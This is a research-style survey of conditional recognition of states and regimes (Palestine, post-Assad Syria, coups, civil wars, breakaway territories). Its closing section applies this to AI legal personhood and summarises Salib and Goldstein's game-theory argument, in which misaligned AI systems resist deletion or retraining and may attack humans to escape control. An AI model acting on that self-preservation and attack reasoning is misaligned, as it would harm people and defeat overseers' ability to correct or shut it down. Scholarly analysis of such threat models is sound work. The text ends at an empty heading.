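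British Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced recognition of a Palestinian state on 21 September. He cited a new Israeli offensive in Gaza, restrictions on aid and faster settlement building (Starmer 2025, *Keir Starmer's statement on the Middle East*). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, replied that a Palestinian state "will not happen". The threat of recognition had not secured the ceasefire, the aid or the promise on annexation.

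Britain's threat was weak from the start. Since 147 states had already recognised Palestine and France had announced that it would too, British recognition could add only so much to Israel's isolation. The July statement also called Britain "committed" to recognising Palestine, so complying could only delay recognition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that British recognition in September would do Israel 3 units of harm, and that recognition a year or two later would do 2. Complying would then spare Israel 1 unit of harm, in return for changing how it fought a war.

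Israel had no assurance that complying with the UK's conditions would even delay recognition. The government wrote that no side would have a veto "through their actions or inactions", which left it free to recognise Palestine whatever Israel did. But Kenyon (2025), in *The UK to recognise Palestine if there is no ceasefire*, read the same statement as a promise to recognise Palestine "if (and only if)" Israel failed to act.

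### A right that depends on somebody else

When a government offers recognition to the party seeking it, as Hughes did to Obregón, that party both makes the concession and gets the reward. Under Britain's threat, Israel had to make the concessions, and the Palestinians would gain recognition only if it didn't. Had the threat worked, they would have got a ceasefire and food but gone without recognition, at least for a time. Any Palestinian faction that cared more about recognition than about a ceasefire therefore had a reason to hope Israel would refuse, and Hamas could help prevent a ceasefire by refusing one itself. The sentence about vetoes may have been an attempt to deal with this, but it weakened the threat to Israel.

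The same British statement called statehood the "inalienable right of the Palestinian people" and "not in the gift of any neighbour", and DW reported the complaint that Starmer was using this right as a diplomatic tool. If the Palestinians are entitled to a state, it is odd for Britain to make recognition depend on Israel's conduct, and especially odd to withhold it because Israel behaved well.

Britain had a partial answer to this objection, since a right to self-determination does not oblige any government to announce recognition on a particular day. Starmer had always presented recognition as a question of timing. Four days before the threat, he said in a press release from the UK government (2025) that recognition should be part of a wider plan so that it would be "a tool of maximum utility". This answer works if recognition was coming soon anyway. But the more certain recognition was,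 the less Israel could gain by complying, so Britain could meet the objection only by giving up some of its leverage.

### Canada's and Belgium's conditions

Canada placed its conditions on the Palestinian Authority. On 30 July Prime Minister Mark Carney said that his government intended to recognise Palestine in September. The Canadian radio station CKOM reported that this plan was "predicated on" the Authority's commitment to reform, which included general elections in 2026 without Hamas and a demilitarised Palestinian state. Abbas had given Carney the commitment by telephone the same day. Canada recognised Palestine on 21 September, along with Britain, Australia and Portugal.

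The objection about rights applies less to the Canadian condition, because the party that had to act was the one that stood to gain. But before recognising Palestine, Canada asked only for a commitment, which Abbas could give in a phone call; the elections and reforms were due afterwards. A year later the British government was still urging the Authority to speed up reform, and urging Israel to release withheld revenues that the Authority needed to provide basic services. So the Authority does not fully control whether it can keep its promises.

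Belgium divided recognition into stages. The Belgian federal government's *Middle East* (2025) records that ministers agreed on 2 September to join the countries announcing recognition at the UN that month. Belgium would formalise the decision by royal decree only after the last hostage had been released and Hamas and similar organisations had been removed from the administration of Palestine. It would not open an embassy or conclude treaties until Hamas had also disarmed and Palestinians had renewed their government through presidential and legislative elections.

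Prime Minister Bart De Wever repeated these terms at the UN on 22 September. He announced the "recognition of the State of Palestine" and said a few sentences later that legal recognition would follow once Belgium's conditions were met (De Wever, 2025, *Verklaring van de heer Bart De Wever*). Chatham House counted Belgium among the states that recognised Palestine that day, although Belgium itself said it had so far made only a political gesture.

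Early in 2026 Foreign Minister Maxime Prévot confirmed that the hostages were free but said that Hamas had not yet given up its role in government (Belga News Agency, *Belgium says conditions not yet met to formally recognise Palestine*). In July Hamas announced that it would dissolve its administration in Gaza. The Flemish Christian Democrats, members of the governing coalition, called for immediate formal recognition, and Prévot had his ministry prepare the decision (Lempkowicz, 2026, *Belgium is preparing to recognize 'Palestine'*). Prévot then said he would send diplomats to check that Hamas had withdrawn before he presented the decree. Apelblat (2026) pointed out in *Belgium to check if conditions are met before recognising Palestine* that Hamas still controlled up to 40% of Gaza and had not agreed to disarm.

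Sending diplomats is more than the Badinter Commission did in Yugoslavia. Belgium also held back its recognition decree for later, while Canada held back little. But meeting the conditions depended on Hamas, which held the hostages, ran Gaza and had no obvious reason to want a Belgian decree in favour of a state that its rival would govern. The Palestinian Authority did want the decree but could neither free the hostages nor remove Hamas. The Brussels Times' *Belgian foreign ministry* reports that the ministry's spokesman, when asked whether Hamas could block recognition by refusing to comply, replied that recognition was not a reward for anyone and restated the conditions.

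Hamas released the hostages under President Trump's twenty-point plan for Gaza, which also brought a ceasefire in October 2025. Hamas promised to dissolve its administration under the same plan. Nothing suggests that Belgium's decree much influenced the release or the promise.

### What followed in the West Bank

The ceasefire came less than three weeks after Britain recognised Palestine, but the timing is weak evidence that the recognitions brought it about. Britain could no longer use recognition as a threat once it had granted it, and the United States, which negotiated the ceasefire, had not recognised Palestine. The recognitions may still have added to the general pressure for a settlement.

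Smotrich called the approval of E1 a rebuke to the countries that planned to recognise Palestine, but the recognitions did not necessarily cause it. Israeli governments had been considering the project for more than two decades and had held back under American pressure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Smotrich had wanted it for his own reasons, and the recognitions gave him an occasion. The history of E1 does show that Israel had taken American objections seriously.

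In August 2026 Israel invited bids to build more than 1,200 homes there. On 8 September the British Foreign Secretary told Parliament that the government was proud to have recognised Palestine but had "not done enough" (UK government, *Foreign Secretary Oral Statement on Israel-Palestine*). He declared the whole occupation unlawful and announced a ban on imports from Israeli settlements, together with sanctions on companies that help to build or finance them. France and Canada announced import bans the same day. The Belgian cabinet had approved a draft decree on settlement goods in July (Belgian Council of Ministers, *Introduction d'une réglementation spécifique pour les marchandises provenant des colonies israéliennes*, 2026).

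Three governments that had used recognition in different ways all turned to trade measures within a year. Settlement goods are a small part of Israel's exports. The British measures would take six to nine months to become law, so it is too early to judge them. Britain can easily reverse them, unlike recognition, if the occupation ends.

### Syria after Assad

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa took Damascus on 8 December 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Sharaa's movement, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), had once been al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. Like the Taliban, HTS was an Islamist group that had won a war while under terrorism sanctions, but Western governments treated it very differently.

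Two days later the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said the United States would recognise a Syrian government that emerged from an inclusive and transparent transition. That government would have to respect minorities, let aid through, keep terrorists from using the country as a base, and secure and destroy any chemical weapons. Several European ministers also wanted Russia to leave its military bases in Syria. In March 2025 American officials added that foreigners should not hold senior posts in the new army, and asked for help in finding missing Americans.

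The rewards arrived in stages, but not because Syria had completed the matching demands:

| Date | What governments released | Where the demands stood |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | American and European diplomats met Sharaa; Washington dropped its $10 million reward for his capture | He had given assurances about terrorism and minorities |
| January–February 2025 | The United States licensed dealings with Syrian public bodies for six months; the EU suspended sanctions on energy, transport and some banks | HTS dominated a caretaker government |
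| March 2025 | Germany reopened its embassy | Two weeks earlier, government forces and their allies had taken part in massacres of Alawites, the minority to which Assad belongs |
| May–July 2025 | The United States and the EU ended most economic sanctions; Britain restored diplomatic relations; Washington removed HTS from its list of terrorist organisations | The cabinet included a few members of minorities; foreign fighters were joining the army |
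| November 2025 | The UN Security Council removed Sharaa from its sanctions list; he visited the White House | Syria joined the coalition against Islamic State; it had held indirect elections, though not in every province |
| December 2025 | The United States repealed the Caesar Act, its harshest sanctions law on Syria | Sectarian killings in the province of Sweida in July had left more than a thousand people dead |

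Trump announced the largest reward, the lifting of American sanctions, on 13 May 2025, before making the requests that went with it. The next day he met Sharaa and asked him to establish relations with Israel, expel foreign fighters, deport Palestinian militants, help prevent a return of Islamic State and take charge of its captured members. Sharaa cooperated against Islamic State, which was also his enemy. He did not establish relations with Israel, and Russia kept its bases in Syria. Within weeks Washington had accepted a plan to put several thousand foreign fighters into the Syrian army instead of sending them home.

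The new authorities did meet some demands. They allowed in chemical weapons inspectors, gave aid agencies better access and shut out Iran, Assad's other main backer. A government replacing Assad had its own reasons to do all of this. It had more to lose by sharing power and restraining its own fighters, and its record on both was much worse.

### Sanctions did most of the work

Formal recognition played a small part in this. Nobody doubted that Syria was a state, and no rival government claimed to represent it. Britain and several other European countries do not formally recognise governments. Syria's new authorities took over its UN mission without the kind of contest that has kept the Taliban out, and Sharaa addressed the General Assembly in September 2025.

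The United States withheld recognition for a while. In April 2025 it moved Syria's diplomats in New York into the visa category for governments that it does not recognise. But in late June, Trump referred to Sharaa as Syria's president in his order ending the main sanctions programme. Washington had dropped the question of recognition without settling whether Syria had met Blinken's conditions for an inclusive transition.

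Syria needed relief from sanctions, which gave the West leverage that non-recognition rarely gives. Syria had willing patrons in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, but they could not make up the loss because American sanctions could also penalise foreigners who did business there. A refusal to recognise Sharaa would not have stopped Qatar from helping to pay Syrian public salaries, but the sanctions delayed it. Qatar was ready to help early in 2025 and waited until Washington approved in May.

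Sanctions relief is also easier to take back. When Congress repealed the Caesar Act, it required the president to report regularly for four years on whether Syria was fighting Islamic State, protecting minorities and leaving its neighbours alone, and allowed for new sanctions if it was not doing so. The threat of new sanctions may fade as investors arrive and lobby against it, but it exists in law, and there is no equivalent for the embassies.

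### Deadlines, stages and rival motives

Britain's deadline made its threat believable, since Starmer would have been embarrassed to let September pass without acting. It also gave Israel less than eight weeks to change its policy, after which Britain had used up its leverage. Belgium set no date, so it could keep waiting with little harm to itself and little effect on Hamas. A deadline is more useful when the other side wants recognition and the two sides are close to agreeing, as the Mexican and American commissioners were in 1923.

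Syria is weaker evidence for staged rewards than it appears. In a staged bargain, governments tell the target in advance which act will bring which benefit, and withhold the benefit if the target does not act. Western governments eased sanctions after the coastal massacres and again after Sweida. Sharaa could reasonably have concluded that the next reward depended on cooperation against Islamic State and Iran, and little on how his forces treated Alawites and Druze. De Wever told the Belgian parliament in 2026 that it made sense to "gradually reward positive developments" among the Palestinians (The Brussels Times, *Belgian PM says recognising Palestine as an independent state should wait*). That is sensible, but it leaves open which developments would count.

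Governments had other reasons for these decisions. Starmer was under pressure from his backbenchers and then from his cabinet, Kenyon reported, and a conditional threat let him move towards them without recognising Palestine that week. Belgium's two steps were partly a coalition compromise. Belga News Agency's *'No ambiguity' about interpretation of Gaza deal, says Foreign minister* reports that two governing parties had resisted a strong stance against Israel, and that one of their leaders stressed the conditions as soon as there was a deal. Trump credited the Saudi crown prince and the Turkish president with persuading him on Syria, and European governments hoped that Syrian refugees would go home. If a government would have granted recognition or lifted sanctions anyway, the target's conduct before that point is weak evidence of whether the conditions worked.

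The two cases also differ in almost every way that might have affected the outcome. Sharaa controlled the capital and most of the country, while the Palestinian Authority governed fragments of territory under occupation. Britain used recognition of Palestine to threaten Israel, a third party, whereas the West offered Syria mainly money and trade. The United States backed the Syrian offer but not the British threat. Any of these differences could explain why Syria cooperated on some points and Israel on none. Both cases are also famous, so they may be no more typical than the older bargains.

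## Statistics and surveys on unrecognised regimes

Researchers who compare dozens of coups, civil wars or secessions can avoid relying on famous cases. They have mostly measured how long regimes last, whom other governments recognise and what becomes of breakaway territories. They have not counted how often a regime met a condition in exchange for recognition, so their results are only indirect evidence about conditional recognition.

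### How long coup leaders last

In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) tested whether hostile reactions shorten the rule of leaders who take power in coups. They used events data (coded records of public acts) to measure reactions at home and abroad, and compared these with how long each leader stayed in office. They conclude that international responses have a "profound influence" on a leader's tenure, especially responses from strong actors.

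They also found "tentative support" for the idea that the reactions of individual states had the strongest effect during the Cold War, and those of international organisations had the strongest effect afterwards. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023) describe two developments in Africa that could explain this. Once Western donors were no longer competing with the Soviet Union, they could more easily make aid depend on democratic reform. International organisations also adopted rules against coups.

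Hostile reactions to a coup include condemnation, aid cuts, sanctions and votes to suspend the country from a regional organisation, as well as non-recognition, and a government often combines several of these. Governments that recognise only states, as Britain does, cannot formally withhold recognition from a junta. The 2018 result is therefore evidence that foreign hostility as a whole shortens a coup leader's rule, but it does not show that refusing recognition would do so on its own.

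Foreign condemnation may shorten a coup leader's rule without making the country more democratic. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, studied how democratic countries became after coups. They argue that coup leaders supported by foreign democracies have a reason to hold elections, which help them keep that support and gain legitimacy at home. Leaders condemned abroad tend to become more authoritarian in order to survive. A condemned general may jail his rivals and still fall sooner, but if another officer replaces him, democracy has not been restored. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American officials, most coups lead to more coups.

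The guide also suggests why condemned leaders cling to power. Many expect to die or go to prison if they leave office, and some constitutions prescribe those punishments for coup leaders. A general who agrees to demands for elections could therefore lose his life, and recognition is unlikely to make up for that. A foreign government that wants elections may have to help arrange a safe exit for him, which weakens the rule that coups should be punished.

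American policy after Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013 shows how unclear the terms of aid can be. American law restricts aid to a government whose army has overthrown an elected leader. Some senators wanted to stop aid to Egypt, while senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that Egypt's generals would stop listening if the United States disengaged. President Barack Obama avoided the word "coup", aid continued and Egypt did not return to democracy. Thyne and Hitch say that the case "presents more puzzles than lessons", because nobody knows what the generals would have done if the aid had stopped. They also say that governments apply their anti-coup policies so inconsistently that coup leaders have to guess what will happen to them.

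### Later evidence from Africa

A study of African juntas, summarised in The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa*, found that neither dependence on aid nor membership in an organisation with anti-coup rules had a discernible effect on them. The officers' reasons for seizing power mattered most and, to a lesser extent, so did civil society's ability to rally people against them.

This does not directly contradict the 2018 study, because the African study measured how exposed a junta was to foreign pressure, whereas Thyne and colleagues measured how foreigners actually reacted. Organisations often ignore their own rules. *Understanding Africa's Coups* reports that the African Union failed to apply its declaration against unconstitutional changes of government in Zimbabwe, Sudan and Chad. If organisations often fail to punish coups, membership will have little effect on juntas, even if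 punishment works when they impose it.

Hostile reactions might also discourage coups before they happen. Schiel and Powell's *Silent Guns* (2017), written after Africa had gone two years without a coup, suggested that would-be plotters were learning from such reactions. Two months later, Zimbabwe's army forced President Robert Mugabe from office. *The 2021 Coup Pandemic*, by Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël, cites a count in which 2021 had more successful coups worldwide than any other year in two decades, and most were in Africa. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* argues that plotters now see "muted international consequences" for seizing power. Coups would be expected to increase if harsh reactions deter them and consequences have become milder, but two years without a coup were too few to show that deterrence works.

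The juntas in Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso also resisted pressure from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) to hold elections by withdrawing from it in January 2024. ECOWAS feared breaking apart, so it reopened talks and lifted most of its sanctions on Niger. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' guide, juntas can now also turn to Russia and China as alternative partners. The 2018 finding that organisations matter most after the Cold War may therefore describe a period that has ended.

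Outsiders rarely restore an ousted leader, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral ‘Attaboys’*. The Council on Foreign Relations' guide lists Haiti in 1991 and Benin in 2025 as examples of reversed coups, and both reversals involved foreign force or the threat of it. Haiti's junta survived three years of non-recognition and sanctions, and gave way only when American troops were about to invade. In Benin, Nigerian aircraft helped loyal soldiers defeat the coup attempt.

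Influencing what a junta does next may be easier. *Electoral Reversals*, a draft paper on more than 200 coups since 1960, argues that foreign governments usually react too late to stop a coup, but that donors have plenty of time to influence the new regime while it is still insecure. The Council on Foreign Relations' guide similarly recommends isolating the plotters while the coup can still be reversed, and negotiating with them once they are firmly in control, with clear conditions for restoring cooperation.

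The usual condition for recognition is an election. Political Violence at a Glance describes coup leaders who hold the elections that foreigners demand and use them to entrench themselves. Counting every post-coup election as a success would therefore overstate what outside pressure has achieved.

### The selection problem

All these comparisons share a weakness that statisticians call selection. Foreign governments do not choose at random which regimes to punish. If the punished regimes already differed from the rest, later differences between the two groups may have nothing to do with the punishment.

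Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 coup leaders face mass protests and each lasts two years in power, while another 50 face none and each lasts six. Foreign governments condemn 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, but the condemnation has no effect. The condemned leaders will last 2.8 years on average and the others 5.2. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that condemnation shortens a leader's rule by more than two years.

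Researchers can correct for this by comparing leaders who faced similar protests, but only if they have measured the protests. Other differences are harder to measure, such as how united the army is or whether the general ever intended to leave.

There is good evidence that reactions depend on the kind of coup. In *Our rule is only temporary*, Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of what soldiers announced after taking power. They found that promising to rule only temporarily reduced protests at home and hostile reactions abroad, but only after the Cold War.

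This could account for some of the 2020 result on authoritarianism. Generals who plan to hold elections are more likely to promise them, and the promise protects them from condemnation, so foreigners more often condemn generals who plan to stay in power. The condemned generals would turn out more authoritarian even if condemnation had no influence on them. Some generals promise elections they never intend to hold, which would weaken this pattern but probably not remove it.

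Governments also respond differently to similar coups. After Mali's coup in August 2020, ECOWAS and the African Union closed borders, stopped trade and financial transactions, froze assets and suspended the country's membership. DIIS's *The “politics of coups” shape the response to West Africa´s military juntas* notes that Guinea and Burkina Faso received only suspensions, asset freezes and travel bans after their coups in 2021 and 2022. The European Democracy Hub suggests that the European Union reacted mildly in Chad because the country had not been democratic before its coup either. If that is typical, the harshest reactions will often follow coups that overthrow elected governments. The leaders of such coups may face more opposition at home, which would shorten their rule regardless of how other countries responded.

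The choice of which regimes to sanction can also hide a real effect. A government may avoid punishing a general whose military bases or minerals it needs, and save its sanctions for regimes over which it has little influence. Sanctions would then look ineffective because governments rarely tried them where they might have worked. A better test would compare similar coups that drew different reactions for unrelated reasons, for example because foreign ministries were busy with a war elsewhere.

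### Whoever holds the capital

Coups usually give the plotters control of the capital at once, but in civil wars the government can hold the capital for years while rebels hold most of the countryside. Landau-Wells used such wars to test whether other states recognise whichever side offers them allies or resources, or follow a simple rule of recognising whoever holds the capital.

The sixty-one civil wars she studied exclude coups and secessions. In about three-quarters of them, the government survived or reached a settlement, and no foreign state claimed that power had changed hands. The rest produced eighteen transfers of recognition to rebels, including more than one each in Chad and Afghanistan. In sixteen of the eighteen, another state recognised the rebels before they had won the war, so states were evidently not waiting for them to control the whole territory. Half of these wars went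 on for at least 6.8 years after that recognition. In thirteen, the rebels also received the country's UN seat before winning.

In Cambodia, control of the countryside counted for little. In 1973 Prince Norodom Sihanouk, who was allied with the Khmer Rouge rebels, told the UN that his side held 80% of the territory and 90% of the population. The General Assembly left Cambodia's seat with his opponent, Lon Nol, who still held Phnom Penh. The Khmer Rouge took the city on 17 April 1975. China recognised the new government the next day, Canada a week later and Britain on 2 May. The new government received the UN seat that autumn without debate.

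After examining the wars in Angola, Cambodia, Chad and Libya in detail, Landau-Wells checked the pattern in the remaining fifty-six. Eleven of these produced recognition before the war was over:

- The rebels already held the whole capital in nine of the eleven. The exceptions were Lebanon, where they held half of it, and Tajikistan, where Russia recognised its ally two weeks before he took the city.
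- The median gap between the fall of the capital and recognition by an ally was two days.
- Rebels with foreign allies controlled oil or other natural resources in fourteen wars, but those allies recognised them early in only two, both times after the capital had fallen.
- In eight of the eleven cases, rebels who held the capital and had an ally's recognition also received the UN seat without a long delay.

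With only eleven cases, the true rate is uncertain. If the wars were a random sample, eight out of eleven would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. They are not a random sample, however, and the case for the rule also rests on how quickly governments acted and the reasons they gave.

The three governments that did not get a UN seat promptly were communist China, the Cambodian government that Vietnam installed in 1979, and the Taliban in the 1990s. The United States was mainly responsible for the delay over China, but a broad consensus opposed the other two. Even the Taliban's allies took 240 days to recognise it after it first captured Kabul.

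A regime that holds the capital can therefore reasonably expect recognition without making concessions. A government that attaches conditions is demanding concessions that most other states probably won't require. The United States has repeatedly withheld recognition alone, and Angola shows that this may achieve little. Other Western governments recognised the left-wing MPLA movement in early 1976, after it had secured the capital, Luanda. The United States vetoed Angola's entry to the UN that June but let it join six months later. It did not recognise the government until 1993, and the MPLA stayed in power throughout.

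Conditions on recognition should have more effect before rebels take the capital, because they cannot yet expect recognition and badly need money and weapons. Landau-Wells cites evidence that France and Italy used their early recognition of Libya's rebels to seek favourable treatment for their oil companies. But a foreign government that recognises rebels early is intervening in the war and may be backing the losing side. The rebels also need its approval much less once they have won.

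The rule also gives both sides a reason to fight over the capital. By Landau-Wells's count, the fighting wrecked or emptied twelve capitals, including Kabul, Mogadishu and Brazzaville. She proposes that the UN stop treating control of territory as enough for recognition and be willing to leave a country's seat empty. It could then refuse the seat to any side that targeted civilians, including the existing government, and every combatant would know this in advance. But members of the UN's Credentials Committee have suggested leaving seats empty in several disputes and almost never agreed on it, so combatants would have little reason to believe the threat.

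### How unrecognised states have ended

Breakaway territories have more difficulty gaining recognition than rebels who seek to rule a whole country. Holding a regional capital is not enough, because most governments wait for the home state to consent. Buzard and colleagues listed twenty-nine territories since the Second World War that won control by force and sought independence. The table updates their 2016 tally to reflect that Azerbaijan finished retaking Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023.

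| Outcome | Tally in 2016 | After the fall of Nagorno-Karabakh |
|---|---|---|
| Rejoined the home state after military defeat | 13 | 14 |
| Rejoined the home state by negotiation | 4 | 4 |
| Gained recognition from the home state | 3 | 3 |
| Recognised by ten or more UN members, but not by the home state | 3 | 3 |
| Recognised by fewer than ten UN members | 6 | 5 |

Of the twenty-one disputes that have ended, two-thirds ended in military defeat. Fewer than one in five ended in negotiated reunification, the outcome that governments withholding recognition usually hope for. Only Bangladesh, Eritrea and South Sudan gained the home state's recognition, and Buzard and colleagues attribute recognition in all three cases to concessions won on the battlefield.

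Somaliland stays in the same row despite Israel's recognition in December 2025, because moving to another would take ten recognitions. It is also unusual in having survived since 1991 without a patron. Buzard and colleagues call it the only case that supports the idea that an unrecognised state can become secure enough to do without a patron. Nagorno-Karabakh was more typical. Its patron, Armenia, lost a war to Azerbaijan in 2020 and did not send its army to defend the territory in 2023. Almost all of the roughly 100,000 Armenians living there fled within days.

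Some of the classifications are debatable. The tally counts Western Sahara as a military defeat, although the dispute continues and dozens of states still recognise the Sahrawi republic. It counts Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb state, as a military defeat too, but the 1995 peace agreement left it with wide autonomy inside Bosnia. In Bougainville, which rejoined Papua New Guinea by negotiation, about 98% of voters chose independence in a non-binding referendum in 2019. Reclassifying one or two of these cases would not change the overall pattern.

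The tally also has no category for annexation by a patron. In 2016 Buzard and colleagues thought that in twenty years eastern Ukraine might look much like South Ossetia, with separatists surviving on Russian support. Russia instead recognised the two separatist republics there in February 2022 and claimed to annex them that September.

These numbers do not show that non-recognition caused the defeats. Buzard and colleagues left out secessions that the home state accepted, such as Slovakia's, so every territory on the list had a hostile home state. Biafra, which Nigeria reconquered in 1970, might have lost its war even with many more recognitions. Non-recognition probably did make reconquest easier by denying the territories open arms supplies and the protection other governments give to accepted borders. If so, it mainly helped the home state's army and did much less to produce the settlements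 other governments said they wanted.

### What residents think

Research on unrecognised states gives little support to the idea that non-recognition also works by turning residents against leaders who cannot get their state accepted. Buzard and colleagues list four explanations from earlier research for why such states last, and one is that residents support their governments. The others are that local elites profit from the situation, that the territory's army makes it hard to reconquer, and that a patron helps.

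A 2010 survey of Abkhazia by Kristin Bakke, John O'Loughlin, Gerard Toal and Michael Ward found that residents had more confidence in the Abkhaz authorities if they thought those authorities provided security, welfare and democracy. Foreign governments can therefore damage a regime's standing by making its people poorer, unless a patron makes up the loss. Russia had recognised Abkhazia two years earlier and was paying for much of its budget, so the results may not apply to a truly isolated territory.

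These surveys also miss many of the people most opposed to the regime. Ethnic Georgians made up nearly half of Abkhazia's population before the 1992–93 war, and most fled. Those who remain may not tell an interviewer what they think of the authorities.

Non-recognition may have affected Transnistria's elite and general population very differently. Buzard and colleagues cite research suggesting that smuggling profits in the 1990s, which went mainly to the elite, may have outweighed the other economic losses. They add that exclusion from European markets and aid became a greater disadvantage as Moldova moved closer to the EU. The harm from non-recognition can therefore grow without new sanctions when the home state is doing better.

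The Turkish Cypriots' 2004 vote for reunification is better evidence of what residents will accept, because it was a secret ballot on an actual offer. Their long-time leader, Rauf Denktash, campaigned against the plan. The result suggests that people can be willing to give up a separate state for an attractive enough alternative, even when their leader opposes it.

People may also disagree about whether foreign governments have recognised a regime at all. Adhikari and Hodge, in *Advancing “Government Recognition in Uncontested States” as a Research Agenda*, studied Myanmar after the 2021 coup. Most governments have avoided explicitly recognising either the junta or its opponents while keeping practical ties with both. Adhikari and Hodge argue that groups inside the country interpret these ties differently and use them for their own purposes. For example, the exiled National Unity Government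 can point to the country's UN seat, and the junta can point to its role in the genocide case against Myanmar.

Adhikari and Hodge also find that citizens challenge foreign governments' decisions and try to change them. A foreign ministry may describe a meeting with a general as technical, but it cannot make people in Myanmar see it that way. The study covers one country and does not estimate how many people hold each view, so it does not show whether ambiguity has helped the junta or its opponents more.

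## What the record suggests about recognising AI systems

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, including the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Legislatures already give it to companies and could give some of it to AI systems. If an AI system pursued goals of its own, people might offer it legal standing in return for safe behaviour, or refuse standing as a penalty. Refusal would matter less if the system could get what it wanted without standing. A system that already controlled money or computing power might resemble an unrecognised regime that already holds the capital city.

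The comparison between recognising AI systems and diplomatic recognition is an inference from the historical cases. Legal scholars who write about AI personhood more often compare AI systems with companies, foreign residents and rival powers.

### The law in December 2026

Courts and legislatures had classed AI systems as objects wherever they had ruled on the question, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). Among American states, Idaho put this into statute in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

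Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor then signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March. Legislators also introduced similar bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

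Some of these bills go beyond personhood. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient, and Missouri's *HB 1769* would stop people from marrying them. Missouri's *HB 2286* would forbid government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather. Lawmakers worry that companies could use AI personhood to escape responsibility for what their systems do, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. A ban passed for that reason is meant to keep humans responsible, so it can succeed without influencing any AI system.

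Bans on standing for AI systems make standing harder to use in a bargain, because a company or official who offered it could not promise the votes for repeal. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and close the question permanently, though a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

People can already trade through AI systems without giving them any rights. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that American law on electronic transactions lets software conclude contracts on behalf of its users. The system itself has no claim to the proceeds. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Filan in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP that if the head of an AI company emptied a system's digital wallet, the law would treat the coins as the company's own.

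### Salib and Goldstein's conflict game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this legal position makes violent conflict between people and advanced AI systems more likely. Their argument covers systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight. It doesn't cover weaker systems, which people can reliably control, or much stronger ones, which might have nothing to fear from humans.

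The systems must also plan ahead and be misaligned, meaning that they pursue some goals people do not want. They need not be conscious.

A company that owns a misaligned system has good reason to delete or retrain it, because the system spends computing power on goals that are useless to the company. A system that expects this has reason to resist, since it could not achieve its goals afterwards. The police and courts would side with the company, so the system also has reason to disable people in general. Salib and Goldstein let each side choose between attacking, which means trying to disable the other permanently, and ignoring it:

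| | People attack | People ignore the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 each | AI system 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI system ignores people** | AI system 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It therefore does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for this result.

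Threatening to punish the system would not help, because it already expects deletion, but a ban on deleting it might. Suppose companies can still make the system work almost entirely for them, but the ban raises the system's payoff from obeying to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to mutual attack, and people prefer exploiting it to ignoring it.

This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have to give up more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile for the system. That leaves them with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the system, so no level of protection works. The system would also find the protection hard to trust, because whatever it gains comes at people's expense and they would be better off taking it back.

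### Why the right to trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. They start with an ordinary sale, in which buyer and seller each get 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. Without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. The seller can cheat in the same way, so neither side risks the deal. With an enforceable contract, whoever cheats has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so both sides do better by performing.

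A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won an all-out conflict. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, people might rent computing power to an AI system for its own purposes, and the system might design a vaccine in return. The system also needs property rights, or its owner could seize whatever it earned. And it needs the right to sue, or people could extract better terms by threatening to damage it.

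Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack. Both sides gain from trading, so people have a reason of their own to keep respecting the system's rights.

Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too, getting 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by showing AI systems that people intend to trade.

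They do not treat these rights as a reward for good conduct. They assume the AI systems are misaligned from the start, and if the systems had to behave well before receiving rights, both sides would remain in the original game, where attacking is the better choice. A government that offers recognition for a concession asks the other side to give something up first, whereas under this proposal people benefit from the trade that the rights make possible.

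Conditions can follow recognition, because a system with property has something to lose. Courts could fine it for small offences and bar it from some kinds of business for larger ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could keep recognising a system's contracts and property only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

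### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

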